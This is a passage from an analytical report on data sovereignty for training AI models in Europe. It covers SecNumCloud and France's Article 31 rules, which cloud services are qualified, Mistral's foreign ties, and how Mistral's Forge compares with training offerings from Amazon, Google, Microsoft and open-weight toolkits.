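European authorities can reach the data too. French investigators can serve orders on Mistral directly, and French protection against foreign access doesn't restrict the French state. Since 18 August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let prosecutors in one member state send an order directly to a provider in another. If the provider stores the data for a public authority, those rules generally allow only orders from that authority's country, so a German prosecutor couldn't use them to get a French ministry's files from Mistral.

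### What SecNumCloud requires

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, grants SecNumCloud qualification to individual cloud services, so a company can have it for only some of its services. The current rulebook is version 3.2 of ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)*, dated 8 March 2022.

Much of SecNumCloud consists of ordinary security requirements, strictly applied. The provider has to keep customers' systems apart, encrypt their data, control and record what administrators do, and erase the data when the contract ends. It has to store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there. Version 3.2 added a major legal component on how the provider is set up and who owns its shares, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* by LSTI, one of the bodies that assess services for the qualification.

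The legal conditions include these:

- The provider must have its registered office, head office and main establishment in an EU country.
- No single shareholder based outside the EU may own more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may not own more than 39%. They also may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
- A supplier that non-European law can reach must have no practical way of obtaining customers' data.
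- The provider must be able to keep the service running without depending on that supplier for its daily operation.

If three American funds each owned 15% of a French cloud company, each would be under the 24% limit for a single shareholder, but the company would still fail the ownership test because their combined 45% is over the limit for such shareholders together. Loans don't count as shares, so HSBC's part in Mistral's GPU loan wouldn't affect the calculation.

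ANSSI qualifies a service for a limited period. In one decision, valid for three years, ANSSI states that the service protects against non-European law. A qualified provider must also give customers a contract clause that lets them recover all their data, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. For a training project, that clause should also cover the weights and checkpoints.

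### The French rules on sensitive state data

Article 31 of the SREN law of 21 May 2024 turned an administrative policy into a legal duty. It applies when a ministry, a state operator (a public body that carries out a task for the state) or one of certain public partnerships uses a private company's cloud service. The data must pass two tests:

- It is covered by a legal secret, such as medical or defence secrecy, or the state needs it for an essential task, such as national security or protecting health.
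- A breach would be likely to harm public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or intellectual property.

The body must then use a service that protects the data from access by foreign authorities that EU or national law doesn't authorise.

A benefits agency with twenty years of claim files would first have to check whether the law covers it, since France's social security funds are legally separate from the state. If the law does cover it, files with medical evidence would probably meet both tests, while a table of payment dates might meet neither. A model trained on the medical evidence could contain some of it, so the agency should assume the rule also applies to the cloud where it later runs the model.

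The duty had little practical force until the government issued the decree that Article 31 called for. The Prime Minister signed it on 14 April 2026, nearly two years after the law, and it took effect three days later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*, the decree lists six public partnerships that the duty covers, including the digital health agency and the national register of applications for social housing. It also required ANSSI to write rules in ten areas, including encryption, staff, data location and access by foreign authorities. Providers prove compliance by holding a French qualification or an equivalent European one.

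An August order made SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory for hosting the state's most sensitive data with private cloud companies, according to *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026). The order took effect about ten days before 1 September, according to *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (Boero, 2026).

Projects already under way with a provider that doesn't comply can get an exemption. It lasts up to 18 months if a compliant French service exists, or one year, renewable, if none does. An agency with a training project under way on unqualified machines could argue that no qualified service offers what Forge does, but a new project can't use this exemption.

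Agencies can use Forge without falling under Article 31 if they train on servers they own and run, because the article covers only cloud services from private providers. The clouds the French state runs for itself, Nubo at the finance ministry and Pi at the interior ministry, are also outside Article 31 and could be used for training if they have enough GPUs. An agency that uses its own servers must still secure and approve its system. It would also be going against general policy, because the government has told ministries since 2021 to use the cloud by default for new digital projects (Szczepanski, 2026, *Trusted Cloud*).

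Article 31 doesn't cover private banks, but they can still ask for SecNumCloud in a tender. OVHcloud (2026), which sells qualified services, says such requirements are becoming more common in finance, among other sectors.

### Which services are qualified

OVHcloud has three qualified services. Customers of Bare Metal Pod rent whole machines, and a second service runs software from the American company VMware. The newest, SNC Cloud Platform, is a pay-as-you-go public cloud that qualified in September 2026. The telecoms group Orange Business added a qualification for dedicated infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud*.

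The most debated case is S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales that sells Google Cloud's technology. It received its SecNumCloud qualification on 17 December 2025. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says that S3NS controls operations, data storage and access, and can read Google's source code for its audits. If that separation works as described, Google could not hand over data in response to an American warrant, because it neither holds the data nor has a way to get it. However, S3NS still needs Google's updates to stay secure over the long term. Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini, is attempting the same with Microsoft's technology.

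| Service | Run by | Status | Use for a Mistral project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare Metal Pod, VMware service, SNC Cloud Platform | OVHcloud | Qualified | Possible place to install Forge, if it has suitable GPUs |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google technology | Qualified | The same |
| Outscale infrastructure | Dassault Systèmes | Qualified | Hosts Mistral's AI Studio |
| Numspot infrastructure | Numspot | Qualified | Possible place to install Forge, if the qualification covers GPUs |
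| Managed Mistral service | Numspot, with Mistral | In progress | Running Mistral's models |
| Mistral Compute | Mistral | No sign of qualification | Training and running models |

Mistral Compute doesn't appear to have the SecNumCloud qualification. Mistral AI doesn't mention it on its Compute page, and a company that sells to ministries would very likely advertise it. A French agency should check ANSSI's public list to confirm this, but for now it should assume it can't send data covered by Article 31 to Compute. Mistral's own clusters would need a qualification too.

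### Whether the Numspot offer includes training

Numspot is the closest thing Mistral has to a qualified French cloud. Its owners are the public investor Banque des Territoires, the postal group's digital subsidiary Docaposte, Dassault Systèmes and Bouygues Telecom. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026) reported in early September that Numspot's infrastructure service, which rents out basic machines and storage, had qualified.

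Two weeks later Numspot and Mistral launched a managed AI service on that infrastructure. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI s'allie à NumSpot pour proposer une IA hébergée en France*, Numspot handles the GPUs, storage, monitoring, updates and security, so customers can use Mistral's models without managing machines. Customers have to ask the sales team for access.

The infrastructure's qualification doesn't cover the managed services that run on it. Numspot began the qualification process for those services in January, and in June was aiming to finish by the end of the year (Numspot, 2026). In a separate announcement, Numspot listed its Managed AI Platform among the services that had passed milestones J0 and J1. ANSSI accepts the application at J0 and the evaluation plan at J1. The evaluation and ANSSI's decision come afterwards, so reaching J1 doesn't mean the AI service is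 nearly qualified.

The joint offer seems to be for inference, since Le Monde Informatique describes deploying and operating models and doesn't mention Forge. Numspot does advertise its wider AI suite as a place to "design, train, test and deploy models", and customers of its AI Trust service can host models they fine-tuned themselves. An agency could therefore train a model on its own servers and run it at Numspot. It might also rent Numspot's GPUs and install Forge on them, but it would need Mistral's agreement and written proof that the qualification covers GPU machines.

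On its AI Trust page, Numspot offers to reduce the risk from American law "significantly", but it also says no foreign jurisdiction can compel it to disclose customers' data. The first claim is safer, because no company can promise how every foreign court will rule.

Outscale has gone a little further towards training. Dassault Systèmes announced in *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (November 2025) that Mistral's AI Studio was available on its Outscale cloud. On its page *AI Studio and Le Chat Enterprise*, Outscale invites customers to "customize, fine-tune, and deploy" models there, on infrastructure qualified under version 3.2. Forge offers much more than fine-tuning. Mistral has also since retired its old fine-tuning service, so an agency should ask for a demonstration before relying on the page.

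### Mistral's own foreign ties

Mistral has its headquarters in France, and its largest known industrial investor, ASML, is Dutch. Its American shareholders include Nvidia and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and General Catalyst. Mistral doesn't seem to have published the combined stake of its non-European shareholders, so outsiders can't tell whether it would pass SecNumCloud's 39% test. ANSSI would examine this if Mistral applied for SecNumCloud qualification for Compute. When Numspot or Outscale runs the service, the ownership test applies to that company, because Mistral is then a supplier.

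Microsoft's shareholding probably matters very little. Its 2024 investment was €15 million, due to convert into shares. At that year's valuation of about €5.8 billion, this would be around a quarter of one percent, far below 24 percent, and later funding rounds would have made it smaller. ITPro's *Microsoft's Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned* described questions at the time about which rights Microsoft had acquired.

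The American office is a more plausible route to the data. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) describe Mistral as having a strong presence in the United States, Britain and Singapore, and Mistral has offered customers processing in the United States since August. A US court would therefore probably accept jurisdiction over an American subsidiary, and might accept it over Mistral as a whole. The court would then ask who controls the files. Mistral could strengthen its position by preventing staff employed in the United States from opening European training data, and a customer could ask for this in the contract.

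It is simpler for American authorities to seek data from Mistral's American sub-processors. If Google Cloud stores some of Mistral's customer data, investigators can serve an order on Google, an American company, without establishing whether they have jurisdiction over Mistral. An agency can therefore learn more about who can obtain its data from the list of sub-processors for a particular training job than from Mistral's nationality.

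Microsoft's agreement to rent Mistral's European GPUs doesn't by itself give Microsoft access to other tenants' files. Microsoft becomes another customer, and the separation between customers has to keep it out of their files as it would anyone else. But if Microsoft runs a job for one of its own customers on Mistral's GPUs in France, Microsoft would normally control that customer's data, and the CLOUD Act would apply.

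Belfiore (2026) objected in July, in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, that the "sovereign" AI sold by Microsoft and Mistral doesn't meet the precise French definition of the term. This is a fair criticism of Mistral's models on the ordinary Azure cloud. The two companies also offer a fully disconnected version of Azure that runs on the customer's own site. With that version, Microsoft would have no data to hand over unless the customer sent it some, though the customer would still depend on Microsoft's software.

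Mistral is also forming partnerships outside Europe and America. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi company, to support AI in Saudi Arabia and the wider region. Saudi law would apply to data on machines there. A French agency's files should not be on those machines, and a contract clause limiting where data is stored and where support is provided from would ensure this.

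### Being cut off

A foreign state can also harm a customer without seeing any data, by cutting off supplies the customer needs. Nvidia's chips are the clearest example. The relevant US rules here are export controls rather than the CLOUD Act, because Nvidia doesn't get a copy of what runs on the GPUs it sells to Mistral. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that would have capped purchases of advanced AI chips by many countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew them in May 2025, before they applied. France was exempt, but the episode showed that Washington is willing to ration chips among EU countries.

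Existing GPUs would keep working after an export ban, so an agency could finish a training run and go on using the model. But it would struggle to replace broken parts, install software updates and add capacity. Training on-premises would not avoid these problems, because the agency's servers would probably contain the same chips as Mistral's.

Where an agency keeps its data and models affects how much a supplier can cut off. If the agency has its own copies, it can survive losing the supplier. Renting everything leaves it without that fallback, even if the rented service is perfectly protected against foreign warrants.

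A French circular of 5 February 2026 made digital sovereignty the second priority in state purchasing, after operational performance. According to Mondaq, it defines sovereignty as immunity from foreign laws with extraterritorial reach, the ability to replace a digital component, and French or European control of key technologies. Mistral does well on replaceability because its models are open-weight, but badly on control of key technologies because of its GPUs.

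A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing argued that better security can't solve the problem of lawful foreign access, and that the state should also treat the matter as one of dependence. The speaker is right about warrants, but access and dependence need different remedies. Encryption keys, staff rules and the choice of operator address access, while spare hardware, copies of the model weights and a second supplier address the risk of being cut off.

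A change of ownership can create both problems at once. Belfiore (2026), in *On ne rend pas un pays souverain en lui livrant une boîte*, describes a clause written by the French provider Clever Cloud that would give a European public body access to the company's technical resources if Clever Cloud ever came under non-European control. Clever Cloud is still seeking SecNumCloud qualification. A ministry planning to build on Forge for years could ask Mistral for a similar clause covering the training software and the people who know how to run it.

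### The EU's own criteria

The European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for use in its own purchasing. The framework rates a service on eight objectives, each from level 0 (no sovereignty) to level 4 (full sovereignty). A tender can set a minimum level for each objective, and a bid that falls below any minimum is rejected. The remaining bids get a weighted score.

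| Objective | Weight | What it would mean for a Mistral service |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who owns Mistral, and who could buy it |
| Legal | 10% | Exposure to foreign orders |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who controls the files, keys and weights |
| Operational | 15% | Whether Europeans can run it without outside help |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where chips and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | Openness, and ease of replacement |
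| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates, audits and European security staff |
| Environment | 5% | Energy and other resources |

The weights make supply chains count twice as much as foreign law, a different emphasis from SecNumCloud's. A service with half marks for supply chain and technology and full marks for everything else would score 82.5 out of 100. A service with zero for law but full marks elsewhere would score 90, ranking higher despite its legal exposure. A buyer that cares about the CLOUD Act therefore has to set a strict minimum for the legal objective and not rely on the total.

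Clever Cloud and OVHcloud jointly won a Commission cloud contract, which shows that European suppliers can win under the Commission's purchasing framework. But the framework isn't a law, and national agencies don't have to use it.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would go further. Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud* describes it as combining industrial policy with a certification scheme for cloud sovereignty that resembles France's SecNumCloud. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the act, and they usually take more than a year over a proposal of this size and often change it heavily. An earlier attempt to write ownership rules into an EU cloud certificate stalled when member states disagreed. For contracts signed now, a French agency should work from SecNumCloud and agencies elsewhere from their national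 rules.

### What public customers have done

Demand from the French state is strong. Budget Minister David Amiel confirmed that the government would hire only "sovereign" AI providers such as Mistral, excluding OpenAI, according to a Reuters report cited by French Tech Journal. However, most of the public projects use Mistral's models, and few involve training.

France's economy ministry and the state's digital directorate, DINUM, set up a trial of Mistral Medium across ministries under the economy ministry's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, which the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages. The agreement gives the forces and several attached research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services on French infrastructure. It predates Forge's launch and doesn't show that the ministry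 trains models with Forge. In Luxembourg, the prime minister's office and the defence, digitalisation and research ministries took part in a partnership with Mistral that covers public administration data, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*.

Caisse des Dépôts is the best documented French case. Numspot runs Mistral's full suite for it, including proprietary models, and reports that the group and its subsidiaries use the platform. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine : Numspot étend son partenariat avec Mistral AI* (2026) presents the September offer as an extension of that work to other customers. But Caisse des Dépôts is hardly an independent judge of the platform. Its division Banque des Territoires is one of Numspot's owners. Caisse des Dépôts also controls the postal group behind Docaposte and was one of the first buyers of Mistral's European Compute Units. It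 has announced only that it uses finished models, so it hasn't yet shown that sensitive files can go through a training run at Numspot.

The public bodies that have gone furthest with training are in Singapore, where SecNumCloud doesn't apply and Mistral is a foreign supplier. HTX has its Phoenix models on its own infrastructure, so a French order to Mistral couldn't retrieve the agency's queries from there. It could still reach any training data or copies of the weights that Mistral had kept. Researchers from DSO and Mistral built DSO's model in a shared environment, and what remained there afterwards matters most for a defence laboratory. Neither agency has published the terms that would show what Mistral kept or what remained in the shared environment.

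## How rival services compare

In March 2026, Salamanca described the training tools of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as cloud-only and too simple for serious work, and told VentureBeat that no other platform provided recipes that work. A recipe is the set of choices behind a training run, such as the mix of texts and the size of the corrections to the weights.

Amazon launched two relevant products on 2 December 2025, more than three months before Mistral launched Forge. Nova Forge lets customers train Amazon's own Nova models, but only in Amazon's cloud. AI Factories put Amazon's machines in the customer's data centre.

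### Amazon's Nova Forge

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced Nova Forge in *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). Customers can add their data to an early checkpoint from Amazon's pre-training instead of a finished Nova model, because a partly trained model learns a new subject more readily, according to AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*. They can then continue through mid-training, a gentler stage for smaller datasets, to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

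Customers can also blend Amazon's training data with their own. One code example in AWS's *Customizing with SageMaker Python SDK* uses 70% customer data, and the rest is Amazon's data on code, reasoning and following instructions. The loan bank could use Amazon's data because its own archive is too small for the example run. In reinforcement learning, the program that scores the model's answers can stay on the customer's systems, as AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* documentation explains.

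None of this fits Salamanca's description of simplified interfaces, and AWS supplies recipes too. For continued pre-training, customers must set up their own cluster in Amazon's cloud, which takes some of the same skills as using Forge.

Amazon's customers have also published a comparison with a leading general model, which Mistral's have not. The chip maker GlobalFoundries reports on AWS's product page that its customised Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, by 20 percentage points on one coding measure and 16 on another. This is a testimonial on a sales page, and GlobalFoundries doesn't say whether Claude could look anything up.

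Salamanca is still right about where Nova Forge is available. AWS's *Nova Forge Region Availability* lists two regions, Northern Virginia and Oregon, so a European bank using the service would have to send its loan files to the United States.

The bank would also have trouble taking its model elsewhere. AWS promises that "every model you build stays yours", but its page *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* describes the output storage as Amazon-owned. Customers can now encrypt that storage with their own key, which an older AWS page, *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*, said they couldn't do. One kind of reinforcement learning, run on machines that AWS manages entirely, produces a package that the customer can use in AWS services but can't download, export or view. Other methods return a storage address. Info-Tech Research Group found no mention in AWS's documentation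 of a way to export the weights.

Amazon's Nova Forge launched at $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists Reddit, Sony and Nomura Research Institute among its early customers, but names no bank.

### Amazon's machines in the customer's building

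With an AI Factory, the customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and runs the GPUs, storage and network. AWS's launch notice (2025) lists SageMaker, Amazon's software for building and training models. Customers could therefore already buy an Amazon training tool for their own data centres when Salamanca said that such tools weren't available there.

AWS's current FAQs cover training, fine-tuning and inference. Training data stays inside the installation unless the customer connects it to a service in Amazon's cloud. Only AWS personnel may operate the equipment, but AWS says they cannot log in to the host machines or read the machines' memory.

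That is Amazon's description of its own design, so a bank should ask for independent evidence, but it is a stronger written assurance than Mistral gives on its Compute page. A bank worried mainly about administrators reading payslips might do better with Amazon's machines on the bank's own premises than with Mistral's near Paris, while one worried about the CLOUD Act would probably choose Mistral's.

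An AI Factory isn't air-gapped, because users reach it through the console of a "parent Region", one of Amazon's ordinary cloud locations. Installation takes about three to six months once the building is ready, and AWS sets the price case by case. Larry Carvalho, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, pointed out that AWS would need staff on site to maintain the hardware. This is far more than a bank needs if it only wants 32 GPUs for a few days. An AI Factory makes more sense for an organisation that trains constantly, such as the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, which AWS presents as a customer.

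Nova Forge's list of locations doesn't include AI Factories, so customers using an AI Factory will probably have to train other models. AWS now has SageMaker recipes for open-weight models including Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen, but buyers would need to confirm that these recipes also work in an AI Factory.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) reports that AWS added Anthropic's Claude models to AI Factories on 2 December, for inference only. Akbank, a Turkish bank, is among the organisations interested. A bank can now use retrieval to connect a leading closed model to its lending files without sending them out of the building, which removes one reason for training a smaller model instead.

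### Google's local versions

*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the service. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, while the connected version runs Google-managed software on the customer's own hardware. Both can run Gemini, Google's main family of models, though in April Gemini was still in preview on the connected version.

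Customers can train models on the air-gapped version, but they have to supply their own training method. Google Cloud's overview describes custom training in notebooks, which are web pages where data scientists write and run code. The notebooks come with GPUs and the standard open-source training libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, according to a Google Cloud guide last updated in September 2025. That was six months before Salamanca's interview, so her criticism was also too broad in Google's case.

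The bank could use a notebook to train a LoRA add-on for Small 4, if the machine behind it had enough GPU memory. Full training needs several servers working together, and the notebook alone wouldn't coordinate them. Google's Vertex AI Training Clusters is a managed service that does this, and Google Cloud names Salesforce and AI Singapore as users of its managed training. But Training Clusters runs in Google's cloud, and the list of services for the air-gapped version doesn't include it.

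There is no sign that customers can train Gemini itself on either version. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* for air-gapped sites lists only uses that run a finished model, on up to 32,000 tokens at a time, or about three of the bank's loan files. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reports that the October update added search with Gemini, a form of retrieval.

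On the connected version, Gemini runs inside encrypted virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists both the model's weights and the customer's prompts as protected. Confidential computing here also hides the model from the bank, which therefore can't copy the weights or train them with its own tools. The same documentation describes the hardware as Google-managed, but Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for buying and maintaining it. A customer should settle who is responsible for the hardware before ordering.

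Google also plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners operate. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reported that a partner can keep the service running for 12 months without a connection to Google and can block updates. That would help a customer who fears being cut off. Google hasn't given a date, and the service would need separate approval in France.

### Microsoft's local versions

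Microsoft's position is less clear. Its disconnected version of Azure runs on the customer's site, and Foundry Local, its product for local machines, is built for inference. But Azure Machine Learning, its older training service, has let customers attach their own clusters and send training jobs to them for some years. If that is still available, Salamanca was wrong about Microsoft too, although the cluster needs a connection to Azure to receive the jobs. A bank should ask Microsoft to demonstrate a training run on the exact version it plans to buy, especially if that version is disconnected.

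### Doing without a platform

The bank could also download open weights and train them on its own GPUs with free software. Nvidia's NeMo, an open-source toolkit for training large models, is a common choice. Google's *End-to-end guide* to fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B across several machines uses NeMo.

This route also lets the bank choose models from companies other than Mistral, which affects how much hardware it needs. Fully training Gemma, which has 31 billion weights, takes about 500 GB of memory, so it could fit on one server with eight H100s, while Mistral's Small 4 needs at least three such servers. Even if Gemma used every weight for every token, one server could train it on the bank's two billion tokens in about 33 hours.

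Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is at the other end of the scale. It has 1.1 trillion weights, so full training would need at least 220 GPUs with 80 GB each. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Ergo's licence lets organisations fine-tune it on private data and run it on their own hardware, subject to an acceptable use policy. A bank that does this can use an American model without an American supplier holding its files.

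The bank also avoids Mistral's platform fee, licence audits and right to change terms during a contract. It can switch to another company's model next year and keep the same tools. It still depends on Nvidia, as it would with Forge.

In return, the bank has to supply the expertise that Mistral sells. It needs engineers who can train a model across many GPUs and restart the job after a crash, and people who can find another 98 billion tokens of suitable text for the example run. Its staff also have to check whether training the model on loans has made it worse at other tasks, and keep the software patched without a supplier's help.

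Salamanca argued that open tools come with generic settings and community tutorials, not recipes that a lab has proved on its own flagship models. Her point applies to Google's guide, which uses a public collection of instructions and Google's own clusters, so a team that copies its settings for loan files will have to experiment. But the computing for those experiments is cheap. At about $7,600 each, 13 wasted full runs on Small 4 would cost the bank less than a year of Nova Forge did at launch. Staff time would cost more than the computing, and the most expensive mistake would be a flawed model that passed its tests.

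### The options side by side

| Option | Where training runs | Stages offered | Who runs the machines | Supplier's access to data | Who holds the final weights | Supplier's legal home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge, on-premises | Customer's data centre | Pre-training to reinforcement learning | Customer | None needed; possible through scientists, support or audits | Customer, but the contract should confirm its rights | France |
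| Forge, Mistral-hosted | Mistral's clusters or Mistral Compute | The same | Mistral, with some tasks left to the customer on Compute | Technically possible during training | Depends on the contract | France |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Two US locations | Continued pre-training to reinforcement learning, from early checkpoints | Amazon | Data and models are on Amazon's systems, under the customer's access rules | Amazon's storage; some models are locked | United States |
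| Amazon AI Factories | Customer's data centre | Training and fine-tuning with SageMaker; Nova Forge not listed | Amazon | None by design, according to AWS | Probably the customer, for open-weight models | United States |
| Google, air-gapped | Customer's disconnected site | Whatever the customer programs in notebooks; no Gemini training listed | Managed service on Google's hardware | No remote connection; depends on who works on site | Customer, for models it trains itself | United States |
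| Google, connected | No training of Gemini listed | Inference | Google manages the software | Encrypted memory protects prompts | Google keeps Gemini's weights hidden | United States |
| Microsoft, local | Possibly the customer's own cluster | To confirm with Microsoft | Customer or Microsoft, depending on the product | Depends on the product and connection | Probably the customer, for open-weight models | United States |
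| Open weights and NeMo | Anywhere the customer chooses | All, if the customer has the skills | Customer, or a cloud company it hires | None on the customer's own machines | Customer, under the model's licence | No platform supplier |

### What was true in March, and what is true now

Salamanca's claim that the large cloud companies' training tools work only in their own clouds was already wrong as a generalization when she made it. It was true of Nova Forge, the closest equivalent to Mistral's product, and still is. Her complaint about shallow interfaces was never true of Nova Forge. Ergo has since weakened her case further, because Amazon now publishes a large model that customers can train entirely outside Amazon's cloud.

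Mistral still seems to have one advantage over Amazon and Google. It offers its own training methods, from pre-training onwards, on machines that the customer administers. Amazon supplies the operators for its AI Factories, and Google leaves customers of its air-gapped version to write their own training code.

That matters to an organisation that has to run its own machines and has never trained a large model. A defence laboratory, a hedge fund guarding its code or a large bank with spare GPUs might be in that position. If such an organisation hired an experienced training team, it could get at least as much independence as Forge offers by using open weights and NeMo.

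The cloud-only claim matters less to a bank that will let someone else run the machines. That bank would choose between Mistral's GPUs in Europe and Nova Forge in Virginia or Oregon. EU financial rules don't forbid sending loan files to the US, but many European banks would probably refuse to do so because of the location alone.
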